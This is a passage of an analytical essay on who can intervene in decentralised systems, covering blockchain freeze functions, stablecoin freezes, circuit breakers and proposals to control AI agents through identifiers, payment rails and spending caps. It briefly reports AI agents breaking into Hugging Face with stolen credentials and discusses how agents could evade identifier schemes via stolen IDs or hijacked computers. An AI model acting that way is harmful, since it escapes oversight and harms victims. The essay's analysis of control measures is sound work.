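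Instead of a ban, Ball wants agents to have permanent identifiers, similar to Americans' Social Security numbers. When a person's agent ordered goods or used a website, everyone involved could see whose agent it was, so the owner could be held responsible. An agent without an owner would have its own identifier and could trade as long as it obeyed the law. If it committed crimes, businesses would refuse to deal with it and its assets could be frozen.

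Ball would still bar ownerless agents from some activities, at least by default. His example is an agent that buys up the houses on his street and has them bulldozed. He would let an agent operate construction equipment only if a person were responsible for it.

People would need identifiers too, which puts privacy at risk. Ball wants to preserve anonymous speech, so a website could check that a person had created an account without learning who that person was. But he would not allow anonymous orders for synthetic genetic material or anonymous cloud accounts with access to large amounts of computing power.

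It is also unclear whether the identifier should be attached to each running copy of an agent or to the underlying model. If each copy has its own, a banned agent could start a new copy and apply for a new number. Ball's alternative is to tie the identifier to the model, so that enough crimes by some copies would get all of the model's ownerless copies banned. This is harder to evade, but it punishes copies that have done nothing wrong. Ball hopes it would also encourage the AI systems that help build future models to make those models better behaved. That depends on those systems caring about what happens to later models, which is a lot to assume.

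Companies already use a simpler version for agents on their own systems. In IT Brew's *Why an AI ‘kill switch’ is complicated*, security specialists recommend giving each agent its own identity, separate from that of the person who launched it, and access only to what its task requires. One also recommends credentials that expire after a set time, so that an agent loses access unless somebody renews them, even if the company has not noticed a problem. This works because one company controls the accounts. Ball's system would need many companies and governments to recognise the same identifiers, and he admits that nobody is close to building it. He thinks governments would have to take part, but he expects an effort led by the US government to fail, partly because Americans distrust federal identification schemes.

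One objection is that an agent planning to break the law has no reason to register. It could also steal an identifier or pay a person to lend it one. Ball does not answer this directly, but his proposal implies a reply. The system can affect even unregistered agents, because businesses can refuse to deal with any agent that lacks a valid identifier. An unregistered agent would still need computing power, and Ball notes that the cost of running a model limits how far agents can multiply. Exclusion from the legal economy would leave the agent with fewer customers and fewer places to rent machines, and it would probably pay more for the machines it could rent.

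That would constrain agents that have to pay for computing, but only if most sellers check identifiers. A few sellers that don't could host many excluded agents, and would have a reason to, since those agents couldn't buy computing elsewhere. Like a freeze on funds, the system would also do much less against an agent that runs on hijacked computers.

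## How control persists after decentralisation

Ball's identifiers would add a shared rule for businesses that deal with AI agents. The internet already runs on shared rules. In *Protocol*, the media theorist Alexander Galloway (2004) argues that such rules keep a network under control even when nobody is in charge of it. He was answering critics who thought control was disappearing along with central command.

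His main evidence is that two parts of the internet work in opposite ways. Under TCP/IP, the rules for moving data, any computer can contact any other directly. Software cuts a message into small packets, which travel independently to the destination. The domain name system is a hierarchy, and whoever runs one level can cut off everything below it. To find www.rhizome.org, a computer queries a "root" server, which refers it to the machine responsible for .org. That machine refers it to the one responsible for rhizome.org, which supplies the numerical address.

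Galloway exaggerates when he infers that somebody who controlled the root servers could make China vanish from the internet within a day. Deleting the .cn entry would break names with that ending, but not Chinese sites under .com or any machine's numerical address. Network operators could also keep using an old copy of the root list, much as a blockchain's operators can refuse a fork. The people in charge of a control point may also decide not to use it, as when ICANN refused Ukraine's 2022 request to revoke Russia's domain endings.

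Galloway's smaller examples are more convincing. In 1999 somebody sued the Swiss art group Etoy, and the court could have shut its website by removing etoy.com from the domain name system. The artists took the site down themselves until the case was over. In December 2002, according to the book's foreword, the network company Verio cut off The Thing, a small internet provider in New York, because activists on its server had published a fake press release in the name of the chemical company Dow. The disconnection also affected about two hundred other projects. Verio did not need the domain name system to do this because it supplied The Thing's connection, so even the part of the internet that Galloway calls anarchic has companies that can disconnect people.

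### Rules that nobody can waive

Galloway compares protocol to the rules of the road. Drivers choose their own routes, but they all have to stop at red lights. The comparison explains well how rules can govern people without a central authority. But such rules don't necessarily let anybody intervene, because a rule that every driver obeys gives nobody a way to stop one particular car.

On Ethereum, for example, a transfer needs the right private key. This rule applies equally to thieves, victims and judges, and no official can make an exception.

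Hu and Rong cite Galloway to show that power now operates through the rules of networks, and to support their view that an agent on such a network has no platform owner who could remove it. Both readings are fair, because Galloway's book uses "control" to mean both the rules that everyone follows and the power of the people who run the root servers. Only the second kind of control lets a person decide to treat one case differently. It therefore matters how many networks have people with this power, and what those people can do.

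### Freeze functions in 166 blockchains

Soon after North Korean hackers stole about $1.5 billion from Bybit, the company's security lab searched 166 blockchains for ways to freeze funds (Bybit, 2025). Its software used AI to look for code that could block addresses, filter transactions or change a running network's settings, and researchers checked each result by hand. Sixteen of the blockchains could already freeze funds, using three types of function. Protos' *Bybit freeze exposé highlights decentralization transparency issues* lists these by blockchain.

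| Type | Where the list of blocked addresses is kept | Who can change it | Blockchains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardcoded | In the blockchain's public software | Developers, if operators install the new version | 5, including BNB Chain and VeChain |
| Configuration file | In a settings file on validators' machines | Validators, core developers or a foundation | 10, including Sui and Aptos |
| Smart contract | In a contract on the blockchain itself | Whoever controls the contract | 1, HECO |

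The third type is the quickest. ForkLog explains that HECO's validators check the contract as they process transactions, so a new entry takes effect across the network immediately. Changes to a hardcoded list take effect only when operators update their software, though anyone can read the list. Outsiders may be unable to see a list in a settings file. The brokerage ACY Securities defended the functions as publicly verifiable and said Bybit had made them sound sinister. This defence is stronger for the hardcoded lists than for the private ones.

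About a tenth of the blockchains had a working freeze function, or about a fifth including the 19 that could easily add one. But Bybit counted every blockchain once, whatever its size, so these shares are a poor guide to how much money people could freeze. Neither group includes Bitcoin or Ethereum, which hold far more money than most of the others.

It is also hard to measure what people could agree to do by searching existing code. Armin Reiter of A31 Labs objected that any blockchain can freeze funds if its validators accept the change, and that the real difference is whether they would. He thinks Bitcoin's would not. Arbitrum was among the 19 without a freeze function, and five months later its Security Council moved the Kelp thieves' ether by other means. Bybit came closer to measuring how quickly a network could act, since validators who already have a blocklist don't have to write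 and distribute one during a theft. Aptos added its freeze function after seeing Sui's validators trap the money stolen from Cetus.

VeChain denied that its source code contained a freeze function but said its software lets validators reject transactions once the community has enabled this. According to VeChain, the community approved a one-time blocklist and the destruction of 727 million VeChain tokens after a $6.6 million theft in 2019.

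The Daily Hodl (2019) reported at the time that VeChain's master nodes, which process its transactions, had already blocked 469 addresses, and that the community had yet to vote on what should happen to them. This casts some doubt on the order of events. The community may have voted earlier on the blocking itself, but if it didn't, a fairly small group froze the money before asking the community's permission.

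### How a company freezes a digital dollar

The issuer of a stablecoin can freeze tokens and reverse transfers without the validators' agreement, even if nobody can do either to ether on the same blockchain. BlockSec, a security firm, describes three functions in the contract for Tether's USDT. One adds an address to a blocklist, which stops its owner from sending the tokens. Another removes the address from the list. The third destroys the tokens at a blocklisted address, and Tether can then issue the same amount to the rightful owner.

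Most stablecoin freezes begin with a request from the police or another agency. AMLBot's *Stablecoin Freezes 2023–2025* found that Tether froze $3.29 billion of USDT at 7,268 addresses over those years, while Circle froze $109 million of USDC at 372 addresses. AMLBot links part of the difference to USDT's greater use in crime, but the thirtyfold gap suggests that the two companies also differ in how readily they freeze funds.

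Tether can freeze USDT much faster than owners can get it back. In November 2026, COINTURK's *Tether, dondurulan USDT'lerin 1,28 milyar dolarını yeniden ihraç etti* reported that, by Tether's own count, the company had frozen more than $7 billion and reissued $1.28 billion to victims and law enforcement. Owners must prove the money is theirs, which can take months or years. According to Bloomberg, Tether's lawyers have discussed fees of up to 20% for reissuing tokens in some cases. Tether says its fees help cover legal costs.

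COINTURK also describes a study by the analytics company BitOK, which found that Tether later released 19% of the USDT it froze on Ethereum in the year from May 2024. It released 1.2% of what it froze the following year, though those owners had had less time to make their case. On the Tron blockchain, 94% of what Tether had frozen before May 2024 was still locked two years later. These figures exclude tokens that Tether destroyed and reissued, so they may understate how much victims recovered. Someone whose money Tether freezes by mistake should still expect a long wait.

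The theft from Binance on 29 October 2026 was the largest test of these powers so far. Thieves took about $6.36 billion across ten blockchains, most of it within 20 minutes. Novaknown's *Binance's $6.36bn Hack* (2026) cites the analytics firm TRM Labs, which found that Tether first froze funds 37 minutes after the main transfers and Circle followed three minutes later. The Paypers' *Tether freezes USD 1.5 bln in USDT after Binance hack* (2026) reports Tether's claim that it acted within 30 minutes. Both figures are close to the half-hour median that Elem and Talmon found for key holders.

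The thieves already had the money when the freeze came, but it worked because they had not yet exchanged all their stablecoins for assets that no company could block. According to TRM Labs' totals in IBTimes UK's *Binance Rocked by $6.3B Crypto Heist as Hackers Drain Wallets*, issuers froze $2.67 billion in stablecoins and Arbitrum's council added a comparatively small amount, together about 42% of the theft. The thieves still held about $2.4 billion, or 38%, in ether and bitcoin, which no issuer can freeze.

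Daodu (2026) reported in *Tether and Circle Froze $2.3 Billion in Hours After the Binance Hack* that some of the frozen wallets did not belong to the hackers, and warned that people who receive stolen tokens could have their own stablecoins frozen.

### Who runs Ethereum's machines

A few companies run or supply much of the Ethereum network, even though ether has no issuer and Ethereum has no council. Around the time of Bybit's study, roughly a third of Ethereum's nodes ran on Amazon's cloud, according to the tracking site Ethernodes. In early 2024, about 84% of the nodes that process transactions used a single program, Geth, though that share later fell to around half or less. In 2025, the staking service Lido accounted for roughly a quarter of all staked ether, spread over dozens of operators, and the exchange Coinbase accounted for more than a tenth.

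Two thresholds determine whether these shares are large enough to stop Ethereum. The network treats a block as final once validators with two thirds of the staked ether have approved it. If validators with more than a third go offline, new blocks still appear but none becomes final. Ethereum then gradually reduces the missing validators' deposits until the remaining validators hold two thirds of the stake again. A group would need two thirds from the start to change what the network accepts as final.

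Amazon hosts a third of Ethereum's nodes, but this doesn't mean it hosts a third of the staked ether, because a node can serve anywhere from zero to thousands of validators. Even if it did, switching those machines off would at worst delay final approval of transactions for some weeks, and their owners could move to another host in the meantime. In November 2022, the German hosting company Hetzner cut off servers that held about a fifth of the stake on another network, Solana, which kept running.

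A dominant program gives its developers less power than its share suggests, since operators decide whether to install each new version. The greater danger is a bug in the program. If validators with two thirds of the stake ran the faulty version, they could approve an invalid block as final, and undoing that would require something like the fork of 2016.

On 20 October 2025, a failure at Amazon's data centres in Virginia showed an effect of this concentration. Amazon later blamed two automated processes that interfered with each other and left an empty entry in the domain name system for one of its databases. The software could not repair the entry, so engineers repaired it by hand. Restoring the database took about three hours, and restoring everything that depended on it took most of a day.

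Ethereum kept producing blocks, but customers of Coinbase and Robinhood had trouble reaching their accounts. Some people who used the wallet program MetaMask saw a balance of zero because Infura, the service MetaMask uses to read the blockchain, was partly down. Their ether was safe, but they could not easily use it. The sanctions on Tornado Cash had a similar effect. In both cases, the companies that connect people to the blockchain were much easier to stop than the blockchain itself.

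### Why a few parties end up with control

Economists at the Bank for International Settlements, which serves the world's central banks, think this concentration is to be expected. In *DeFi risks and the decentralisation illusion* (2021), Aramonte, Huang and Schrimpf examine lending and trading services that run on smart contracts. They argue that nobody can write code that covers every future event, so every such service needs a way for people to decide what it should do when something unexpected happens. They add that power over blockchains tends to collect in a few hands, partly because insiders receive many of the coins at the start and validators with more coins earn more. They think regulators can reach these services through the people who make the decisions.

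The economists give good reason to expect that somebody is in charge of most large services. Their argument is strong for a service that has to keep adapting to changing conditions. A lender, for example, must decide which tokens to accept as collateral, and the Kelp theft showed how suddenly the right answer can change. The argument is weaker for a program with a simple, fixed task, such as Tornado Cash's pools, which have worked for years without anyone making decisions about them. Even a service with somebody in charge may decide too slowly, as Aave did after the Kelp theft, and the argument doesn't give good reason to expect that this person can act within half an hour.

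*Could financial infrastructure be used to govern AI agents?*, a post on the Bank of England's staff blog, is based on a similar expectation. Denton, who works on payments at the Bank but gives his own views in the post, suggests controlling AI agents through the payment systems they use. Payments are easy to count, and a few banks, card networks and processors handle most of them. These companies already have to watch for money laundering and refuse some customers. If agents came to depend on them, he argues, withdrawing access could work as a kill switch.

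Denton would set separate rules for agents and leave people's accounts alone. Agents' wallets would have to be registered and could have limits on how much they spend and on what. Companies would flag unusual payments, and someone authorised in advance could cut an agent off in an emergency. He likes that the authorities can loosen these rules if the fears turn out to be exaggerated.

He accepts that agents could use cryptocurrency instead, but argues that most suppliers and workers still want ordinary money. An agent would therefore have to go through an exchange or a stablecoin issuer, and such companies tend to become control points even in decentralised finance. The Binance theft supports his point about stablecoins, but the $2.4 billion in ether and bitcoin shows that large sums can stay outside the system until their holder wants to spend them.

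Denton's claim that AI systems without financial access cannot act at a meaningful scale is less convincing. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 ran on OpenAI's machines and used stolen credentials, so blocking payments would not have slowed them. The proposal also requires companies to tell an agent's account from a person's. Denton mentions a journalist whose AI agent bought a dozen eggs for $31 without asking him. That payment looks like any other grocery order, and a spending limit high enough to be useful would let it through.

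### Brakes that work without people

Half an hour is fast for a person, but software can act much faster. Stock markets had this problem before blockchains did, and they dealt with it by letting software stop other software.

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, US share prices collapsed and recovered within about half an hour, in what is now called the flash crash. Two US regulators, the SEC and the CFTC, reconstructed it in *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010*. At 2:32 pm a large investor started a program to sell 75,000 E-Mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. These contracts are bets on the future level of the S&P 500 share index and trade on the Chicago Mercantile Exchange. The program aimed to sell 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price. High-speed trading firms began passing the contracts back and forth among themselves, which raised the volume,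 so the program sold faster.

The price of the E-Mini fell by 1.7% in fifteen seconds shortly after 2:45 pm. At 2:45:28 an exchange safeguard stopped trading in it for five seconds, without needing anyone's approval, because the next orders in line threatened to set off a chain of further falls. Some sellers held back, buyers returned, and when trading resumed the price steadied and then began to rise.

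The pause applied only to the E-Mini. Individual shares traded on other exchanges, and many of them kept falling. The firms that normally stood ready to buy those shares had their own automatic brakes, which suspended their trading when prices moved too far. Each brake protected the firm that had set it, but together they removed most of the buyers. Sell orders then matched with "stub quotes", placeholder offers that nobody expected to use, and some shares in the consulting company Accenture sold for a cent. The New York Stock Exchange slowed trading in shares whose prices were moving sharply, but traders could send their orders to exchanges that had not. A market-wide halt also existed, but prices never fell far enough to trigger it.

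People intervened after the crash. That evening, the exchanges agreed to cancel more than 20,000 trades made at prices at least 60% away from their level just before the crash, which they could do because their rules already allowed them to undo obvious errors. In June 2010, regulators began requiring every US exchange to pause trading in a share when its price moved too far in five minutes, so that traders could no longer avoid a pause by moving to another exchange.

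This was a shared rule of the kind Galloway describes, but the people who wrote it had built the intervention into it in advance. An automatic brake works well when its designers know what kind of trouble to expect and when no one can bypass it. No such brake covers all blockchains, so if one is paused, a thief can still use the others.

Binance lost about $300 million a minute while most of the money was being stolen. An automatic limit that suspended withdrawals after the first $500 million would have taken effect in about two minutes, long before the first freeze. It would also have delayed honest customers whenever many of them wanted to withdraw at once, when they would object most.

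### Who else can use a control point

Such a limit might not have protected Binance, because the thieves had got into the system meant to stop them and could perhaps have raised the limit themselves. The Korea Times' *Hackers steal $6.3 bil. from Binance in record heist* (2026) reports that they used a compromised laptop and manipulated the software that approved transactions. Binance found no evidence that they had stolen a private key.

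The main objection to control points is that they work for whoever holds them. The thieves who took over the administrative powers of Drift's council used them to remove the limits on withdrawals. A censor can use a control point without breaking in if its holder cooperates. In April 2026, Tether froze $344 million on information from US authorities, who publicly linked the addresses to Iran's central bank the next day. Many people will approve of that, but the contract doesn't check the reason for a freeze, and the same function would work against a dissident's savings if the authorities asked and Tether agreed. A complaint from Dow about a fake press release was enough for Verio to disconnect two hundred projects that had nothing to do with it.

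Technical means alone can't ensure that a power to stop thieves is used only for good purposes. This objection is less persuasive as a case for having no such power, because the harm from misuse depends a great deal on how much one party can do alone. The thieves who controlled Binance's approvals had no control over Tether or Circle, which froze more than a third of the stolen funds.

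## What the power to intervene costs, and what its absence costs

Some builders would rather give up the power to intervene than guard it against misuse. They may lose less than it seems, because anyone who can intervene to stop a theft can usually also break promises, and people spend a lot of money protecting themselves against that.

### What a promise is worth when nobody can break it

Suppose a shopkeeper sells through an online marketplace owned by one company. The company keeps fees low at first to attract sellers. Once the shopkeeper depends on the marketplace, the company can raise the fees, promote its own goods or close the account. A sensible shopkeeper expects this and invests less in the shop. If the company could not change the rules, both might do better, since the company could recruit sellers more easily.

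*Some simple economics of the blockchain* (Catalini and Gans, 2020) describes the possible savings in terms of two costs. One is the cost of verification, or of checking the facts of a deal, such as whether the buyer has the money. Online, people usually pay a middleman to do this, and they risk the middleman misusing their data or refusing their transaction. On a blockchain, anyone can check who owns a coin for almost nothing.

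The cost of networking is the cost of starting and running a marketplace without putting anyone in charge. A marketplace with no users is worth little to the first person who joins, so a company normally spends heavily on attracting people and recovers the money later through its control of the marketplace. Bitcoin rewarded its early participants with coins that would gain value if the network grew. Within eight years, the total value of those coins rose from zero to $180 billion.

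Catalini and Gans expect the savings from blockchains to come from more competition, more privacy and the lack of a central party that can exclude people or fail. They think a blockchain is unlikely to handle each transaction more cheaply than a middleman, which makes sense when thousands of machines repeat the same work.

These savings depend on nobody keeping control. If a network's developers can decide who may update the record, users have to rely on contracts and the developers' reputation, as they would with any other company. An upgrade key has a similar effect on a smart contract.

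The value of the promise also depends on what people would have without it. Bitcoin's rules fix the supply of coins. Catalini and Gans think this may help people whose governments cannot keep their monetary promises, but it may do nothing for people who already have a reliable, independent central bank. Many Bitcoin users also let a company hold their private keys, so they trust a middleman anyway. Allen and colleagues ask whether new markets for data and AI models could attract more users by giving up control of some decisions, but do not answer the question.

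### Building without asking first

Open networks also let newcomers build things without asking permission. In *Permissionless Innovation*, a book from the market-oriented Mercatus Center, Thierer (2016) argues that people should be free to try new technologies unless somebody can make a compelling case that they will do serious harm. He contrasts this with the precautionary principle, under which developers must first prove that an invention is safe. One of his examples is 23andMe, which US regulators ordered in 2013 to stop marketing health information from its $99 genetic test. The losses from such orders are easy to overlook because nobody can count the services that people would otherwise have built.

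Easy entry also lets in fraud. Catalini and Gans point out that a few lines of code are enough to launch a new token, and that fraudulent projects, as well as honest ones, have raised money from inexperienced investors.

Thierer makes a good case for letting people start without permission, but his argument depends on somebody being able to stop them afterwards. He writes that "problems, if any develop, can be addressed later", which is only true if somebody can still act later. On the web, for example, anyone can publish a site without approval, and the hosting company can take it down.

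Thierer accepts that precaution may make sense when harm is highly probable, tangible, immediate, irreversible and catastrophic. Theft from a smart contract is tangible, immediate and often irreversible, but rarely catastrophic for society. His test would therefore not justify making every new exchange wait for official approval. It also gives some support to the proposed repeal of the EU's stop-function rule, which covers only contracts for sharing data. The test is much less helpful for AI agents that can copy themselves, because they might do far more damage than a thief, but nobody knows how likely that is.

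### When nobody can undo a mistake

Catalini and Gans note that middlemen can still be useful in unusual cases, such as reversing a card payment, even when software checks all the facts. On an open blockchain, a bug can leave users with "little recourse" except to try to organise a hard fork. In 2017 somebody accidentally destroyed code that hundreds of Parity wallets shared, and the owners lost access to the ether inside them.

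Those owners had at least chosen to use the wallets, but some of the harm falls on people who made no such choice. North Korean hackers took nearly $600 million in the first half of 2026, according to figures from the security firm Blockaid in The Block's *Crypto hacks hit record high in H1 2026* (2026). The people North Korea threatens never agreed to the terms of a smart contract. Because users benefit from an unbreakable promise while outsiders bear part of the harm, users will tend to give up the power to intervene more often than is good for everyone.

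Builders also have a reason to wait before giving up the power to intervene. A builder who keeps an upgrade key can still destroy it later, but cannot recover it once it is destroyed. Economists call the benefit of keeping such a choice open its option value.

For example, suppose a new lending service has a 20% chance of containing a flaw that would cost its users $30 million, and that a year of cautious use will reveal the flaw in time for a key holder to fix it. Destroying the key on the first day means an expected loss of $6 million. If keeping it for a year costs $1 million in lost trust, waiting saves $5 million on average. (These figures are invented.) But if the builder would learn nothing during the year, waiting only postpones the decision. Users may also doubt that the builder will destroy the key after the year is over.

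### How much thieves take and how much comes back

The analytics firm Chainalysis put thefts of cryptocurrency at $3.41 billion from January to early December 2025, compared with $3.38 billion the year before, according to TodayOnChain's *Crypto hacks hit $3.4 billion in 2025, attacks on individual wallets rise*. The theft from Bybit accounted for over 40% of the 2025 total.

Most cases were much smaller. Fortune's *North Korea stole a record amount of crypto* (2025) reports that Chainalysis also counted 158,000 break-ins to personal wallets. Emergency powers do little for these victims, because no security council will meet over a stolen $500. Banks, by contrast, deal with disputed card payments of that size every day.

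Thefts rose in the first half of 2026, but losses fell. According to The Block's *Crypto hack losses fall below $1 billion in H1 2026*, Immunefi, a company that pays people to report flaws, counted about $972 million in losses. Blockaid counted slightly over $1 billion. TRM Labs' *H1 2026 Crypto Hacks Reach Record High* attributes most of the losses to the thefts from Drift and Kelp, and the decline to the lack of any theft as large as the biggest of 2025. Then in October, thieves took about $6.36 billion from Binance. Adding this to Immunefi's count gives at least $7.3 billion for 2026, more than twice the total for 2025.

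Victims recover little of what they lose. Global Ledger's *NEW REPORT* compares the value returned with the total value stolen in the same half-year.

| | First half of 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Incidents | 119 | 224 |
| Incidents with some recovery | 5 (4.2%) | 16 (7.1%) |
| Share of stolen value returned | 4.6% | 10.86% |

The improvement may not mean that people have become better at recovering money. The Bybit theft was so large that it alone would have lowered the 2025 share if little of that money was recovered. So few incidents had any recovery that the difference could also be due to chance.

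These shares are far lower than the 38% average that Elem and Talmon found, but their figure covers only cases in which key holders intervened, and it measures how much of the damage they contained, not how much victims got back. The share returned for 2026 will depend heavily on what happens to frozen money. If Binance recovers everything that the stablecoin issuers and Arbitrum's council froze, about a third of the year's known losses will have come back. If it recovers nothing, the share could be close to 1%.

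### When emergency powers pay for themselves

Emergency powers can cause losses as well as prevent them, and the calculation has to include both. Suppose a network has a 10% chance each year of a theft in which its council could freeze $71 million, the amount that Arbitrum's council froze in April 2026. The council would then save users an average of $7.1 million a year.

Now suppose that thieves who captured the council's powers could take $2 billion. The powers cost more than they save once the yearly chance of capture exceeds

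$$\frac{0.10 \times \$71\text{ million}}{\$2{,}000\text{ million}} \approx 0.36\%$$

or about once in 280 years. The 10% and the $2 billion are assumptions. The $71 million is real, but treating all of it as saved is generous, since the courts may give it to somebody other than the victims of the theft.

The sum also leaves out the value of the promise that the council's existence weakens. If $p$ is the yearly chance of a theft, $F$ the amount the council could freeze, $q$ the yearly chance of capture, $L$ the loss from capture and $V$ what the stronger promise would be worth to users each year, the powers are worth having when

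$$pF > qL + V$$

Different assumptions give very different results.

| Assumptions | Powers stop paying when the yearly chance of capture exceeds |
|---|---|
| Starting example, with $V = 0$ | 0.36% |
| One such theft every year | 3.6% |
| Capture loses $285 million, as at Drift | 2.5% |
| The stronger promise is worth $3 million a year | 0.2% |
| The stronger promise is worth $8 million a year | They never pay |

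A 10% chance of theft may be too low an estimate for a network like Arbitrum, where people froze stolen money twice in 2026. The capture of Drift's council that year shows that capture is also a real danger, though one case is not enough to estimate how often it happens. A $2 billion loss might also destroy a network that could survive many smaller thefts, which is a reason to accept less risk than the calculation suggests.

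The hardest figure to find is the value users place on the promise that nobody can touch their money. If the $2 billion is all the money that users keep on the network, the council's yearly saving of $7.1 million equals 0.36% of it. Users who would accept a return 0.36 percentage points lower in exchange for that promise would be better off without the council, even if nobody ever captured the council. Some users would gladly accept this, but others wouldn't give up any of their return.

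The calculation counts only users. Including the harm that stolen money does to other people would strengthen the case for the council.

### Whether the benefits have appeared

Immunefi says it helps protect decentralised finance services that hold more than $180 billion, but this is the company's own figure and may count some money twice. When someone pledges Kelp's token on Aave, for example, the same ether can appear in both services' totals. Deposits also don't measure how much better off the services make people. In 2020, Catalini and Gans found that blockchains had very few uses outside cryptocurrency and finance, because checking facts about the physical world is as expensive as before.

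Markets for privately owned computing power are an attempt to find such a use, and their advertised prices are low. In late 2025, the Theta network claimed savings of 50 to 70%, and Akash reported savings of 70 to 85% compared with Amazon's cloud. Allen and colleagues conclude that the industry has mostly shown that decentralised AI can work, but has not yet properly measured where it is cheaper than centralised rivals.

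Allen and colleagues consider the price per hour misleading because slow connections between machines can make a job take longer. For instance, a machine that costs 70% less per hour but takes four times as long makes the job 20% more expensive. They think the best candidates are small jobs that can wait, such as summarising meetings or reviewing documents.

The low prices may also come from subsidies. Wu (2026), in *Where AI meets blockchain*, reports that Chutes, Bittensor's leading subnet, paid out 20 to 40 times as much in token rewards as it earned from customers. Bittensor as a whole had $43 million in revenue in the first quarter of 2026, while Akash earned about $1 million from leases in the first quarter of 2025 and less in later quarters. The network io.net lists 327,000 devices, but only about 2,000 to 7,000 are active on a typical day. The listed total includes old registrations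 and fake devices from an attack in 2024.

Wu points out that Amazon, Microsoft and Google also subsidised their cloud businesses early on, which is a fair reason not to write these networks off. But when a customer pays a twentieth of what a service costs, the low price does not show that decentralisation makes computing cheaper, because token holders are paying for most of it.

Payments by AI agents are at an earlier stage. Charging a few cents for a web page has failed many times, partly because people find it tiring to decide whether each page is worth the money. Allen and colleagues think agents could make these decisions quickly within limits their owners set. They also say cryptocurrency is still little used for payments, and want its supporters to show with measurements that it works better for agents than ordinary payment systems.

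Agents' payments benefit from open entry, since an agent can get a wallet without a bank's approval. But most of these payments use stablecoins, which issuers can usually freeze, so they are no evidence that people value money nobody can freeze. An experiment in which the Bitcoin Policy Institute gave 36 AI models a series of decisions about money is slightly more relevant. Wu reports that 53% chose stablecoins for payments, while 79% chose Bitcoin for long-term savings. The models' answers may just reflect what people have written about Bitcoin.

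There is better evidence for the benefits of letting anyone build than for the benefits of letting nobody intervene. Evidence is missing partly because these networks are poorly measured. According to Wu, no independent body checks how much computing they provide, and nobody has good figures on how much agents do.

### Between a master key and no key at all

Builders can limit the power to intervene instead of giving one person total control or giving nobody any. There are several ways to do this, and each makes the power less useful in some emergencies.

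| Design | What it protects against | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting period | Changes that users have no time to notice or escape | Urgent action |
| Cap on each use | Losing everything at once | Stopping the largest thefts in full, and large legitimate payments |
| Expiry date | A power that lasts longer than its purpose | Help with flaws that appear later |
| Key split among several people | One dishonest, careless or hacked key holder | Speed, and any action that too few holders support |

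A two-day waiting period would have given somebody at Drift time to notice that the exchange was about to accept a worthless token. The same delay on Arbitrum could have let the Kelp thieves move their ether. Builders can avoid part of this conflict by letting a council freeze money at once but making it wait before moving the money or changing the rules. Someone who captured the council could still freeze honest users' accounts, perhaps to demand a ransom, but could not empty them.

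A cap on how much a council can move limits the loss if the council is captured. Suppose the council in the earlier calculation could move at most $100 million a week, and users could remove a captured council within that week. It could still freeze the full $71 million, but capture would cost $100 million instead of $2 billion. The council's powers would then be worth having up to a 7.1% yearly chance of capture, twenty times the earlier threshold. This protection depends on the council being unable to lift the cap immediately, as Drift's council could with its withdrawal limits.

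Caps also suit AI agents. If an agent holds $50,000 and can spend at most $500 a day, anyone who tricks it needs a hundred days to take everything, and its owner can read the first day's payments the next morning. But the agent cannot make a sensible $2,000 purchase without help. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (Gong, 2026) argues that limits like this are the source of an agent's economic value, because people can only hand over tasks when it is safe to do so. The paper weighs the savings from automation against the cost of checking and supervising agents, but does not measure either. Its argument fits what companies are doing, since Wu finds that most agents already have spending limits or lists of approved actions.

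An expiry date on the power to intervene suits a new contract, because its builders expect to find the worst flaws early. But thieves may find a flaw after the date has passed, as they did in Balancer's older pools. Builders could instead let users vote to renew the power, though users might let it lapse through lack of interest. And if users can keep renewing it, the builders' promise to give it up is worth less.

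Splitting a key makes theft harder but can delay an urgent response. Suppose a council has twelve members and there is an 80% chance of reaching each of them within an hour. If nine must sign, the council can act within the hour 79% of the time. If seven are enough, it can do so 98% of the time, but thieves have to win over two fewer people. These figures assume that each member's availability is independent of the others', and a holiday could make many of them unreachable at once. Splitting the key also protects less against theft if the same deception works on several members, as it did at Drift.

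Limits like these can preserve part of the value of an unbreakable promise. If the code caps what a council can take, and nobody can raise the cap without a month's notice, users can check the most they could lose to the council before they have a chance to leave. They still have to trust the council, but only with that amount.

Builders could also let users decide. An exchange could offer two pools that differ only in whether they have an emergency council. Thierer favours this kind of choice because he thinks people often manage risks better themselves than through a rule that applies to everyone. If the pool without a council attracted the same deposits while paying less interest, the difference in interest would help to show how much users value the absence of a council, after allowing for the risk of theft. It would not include the harm to people who use neither pool.
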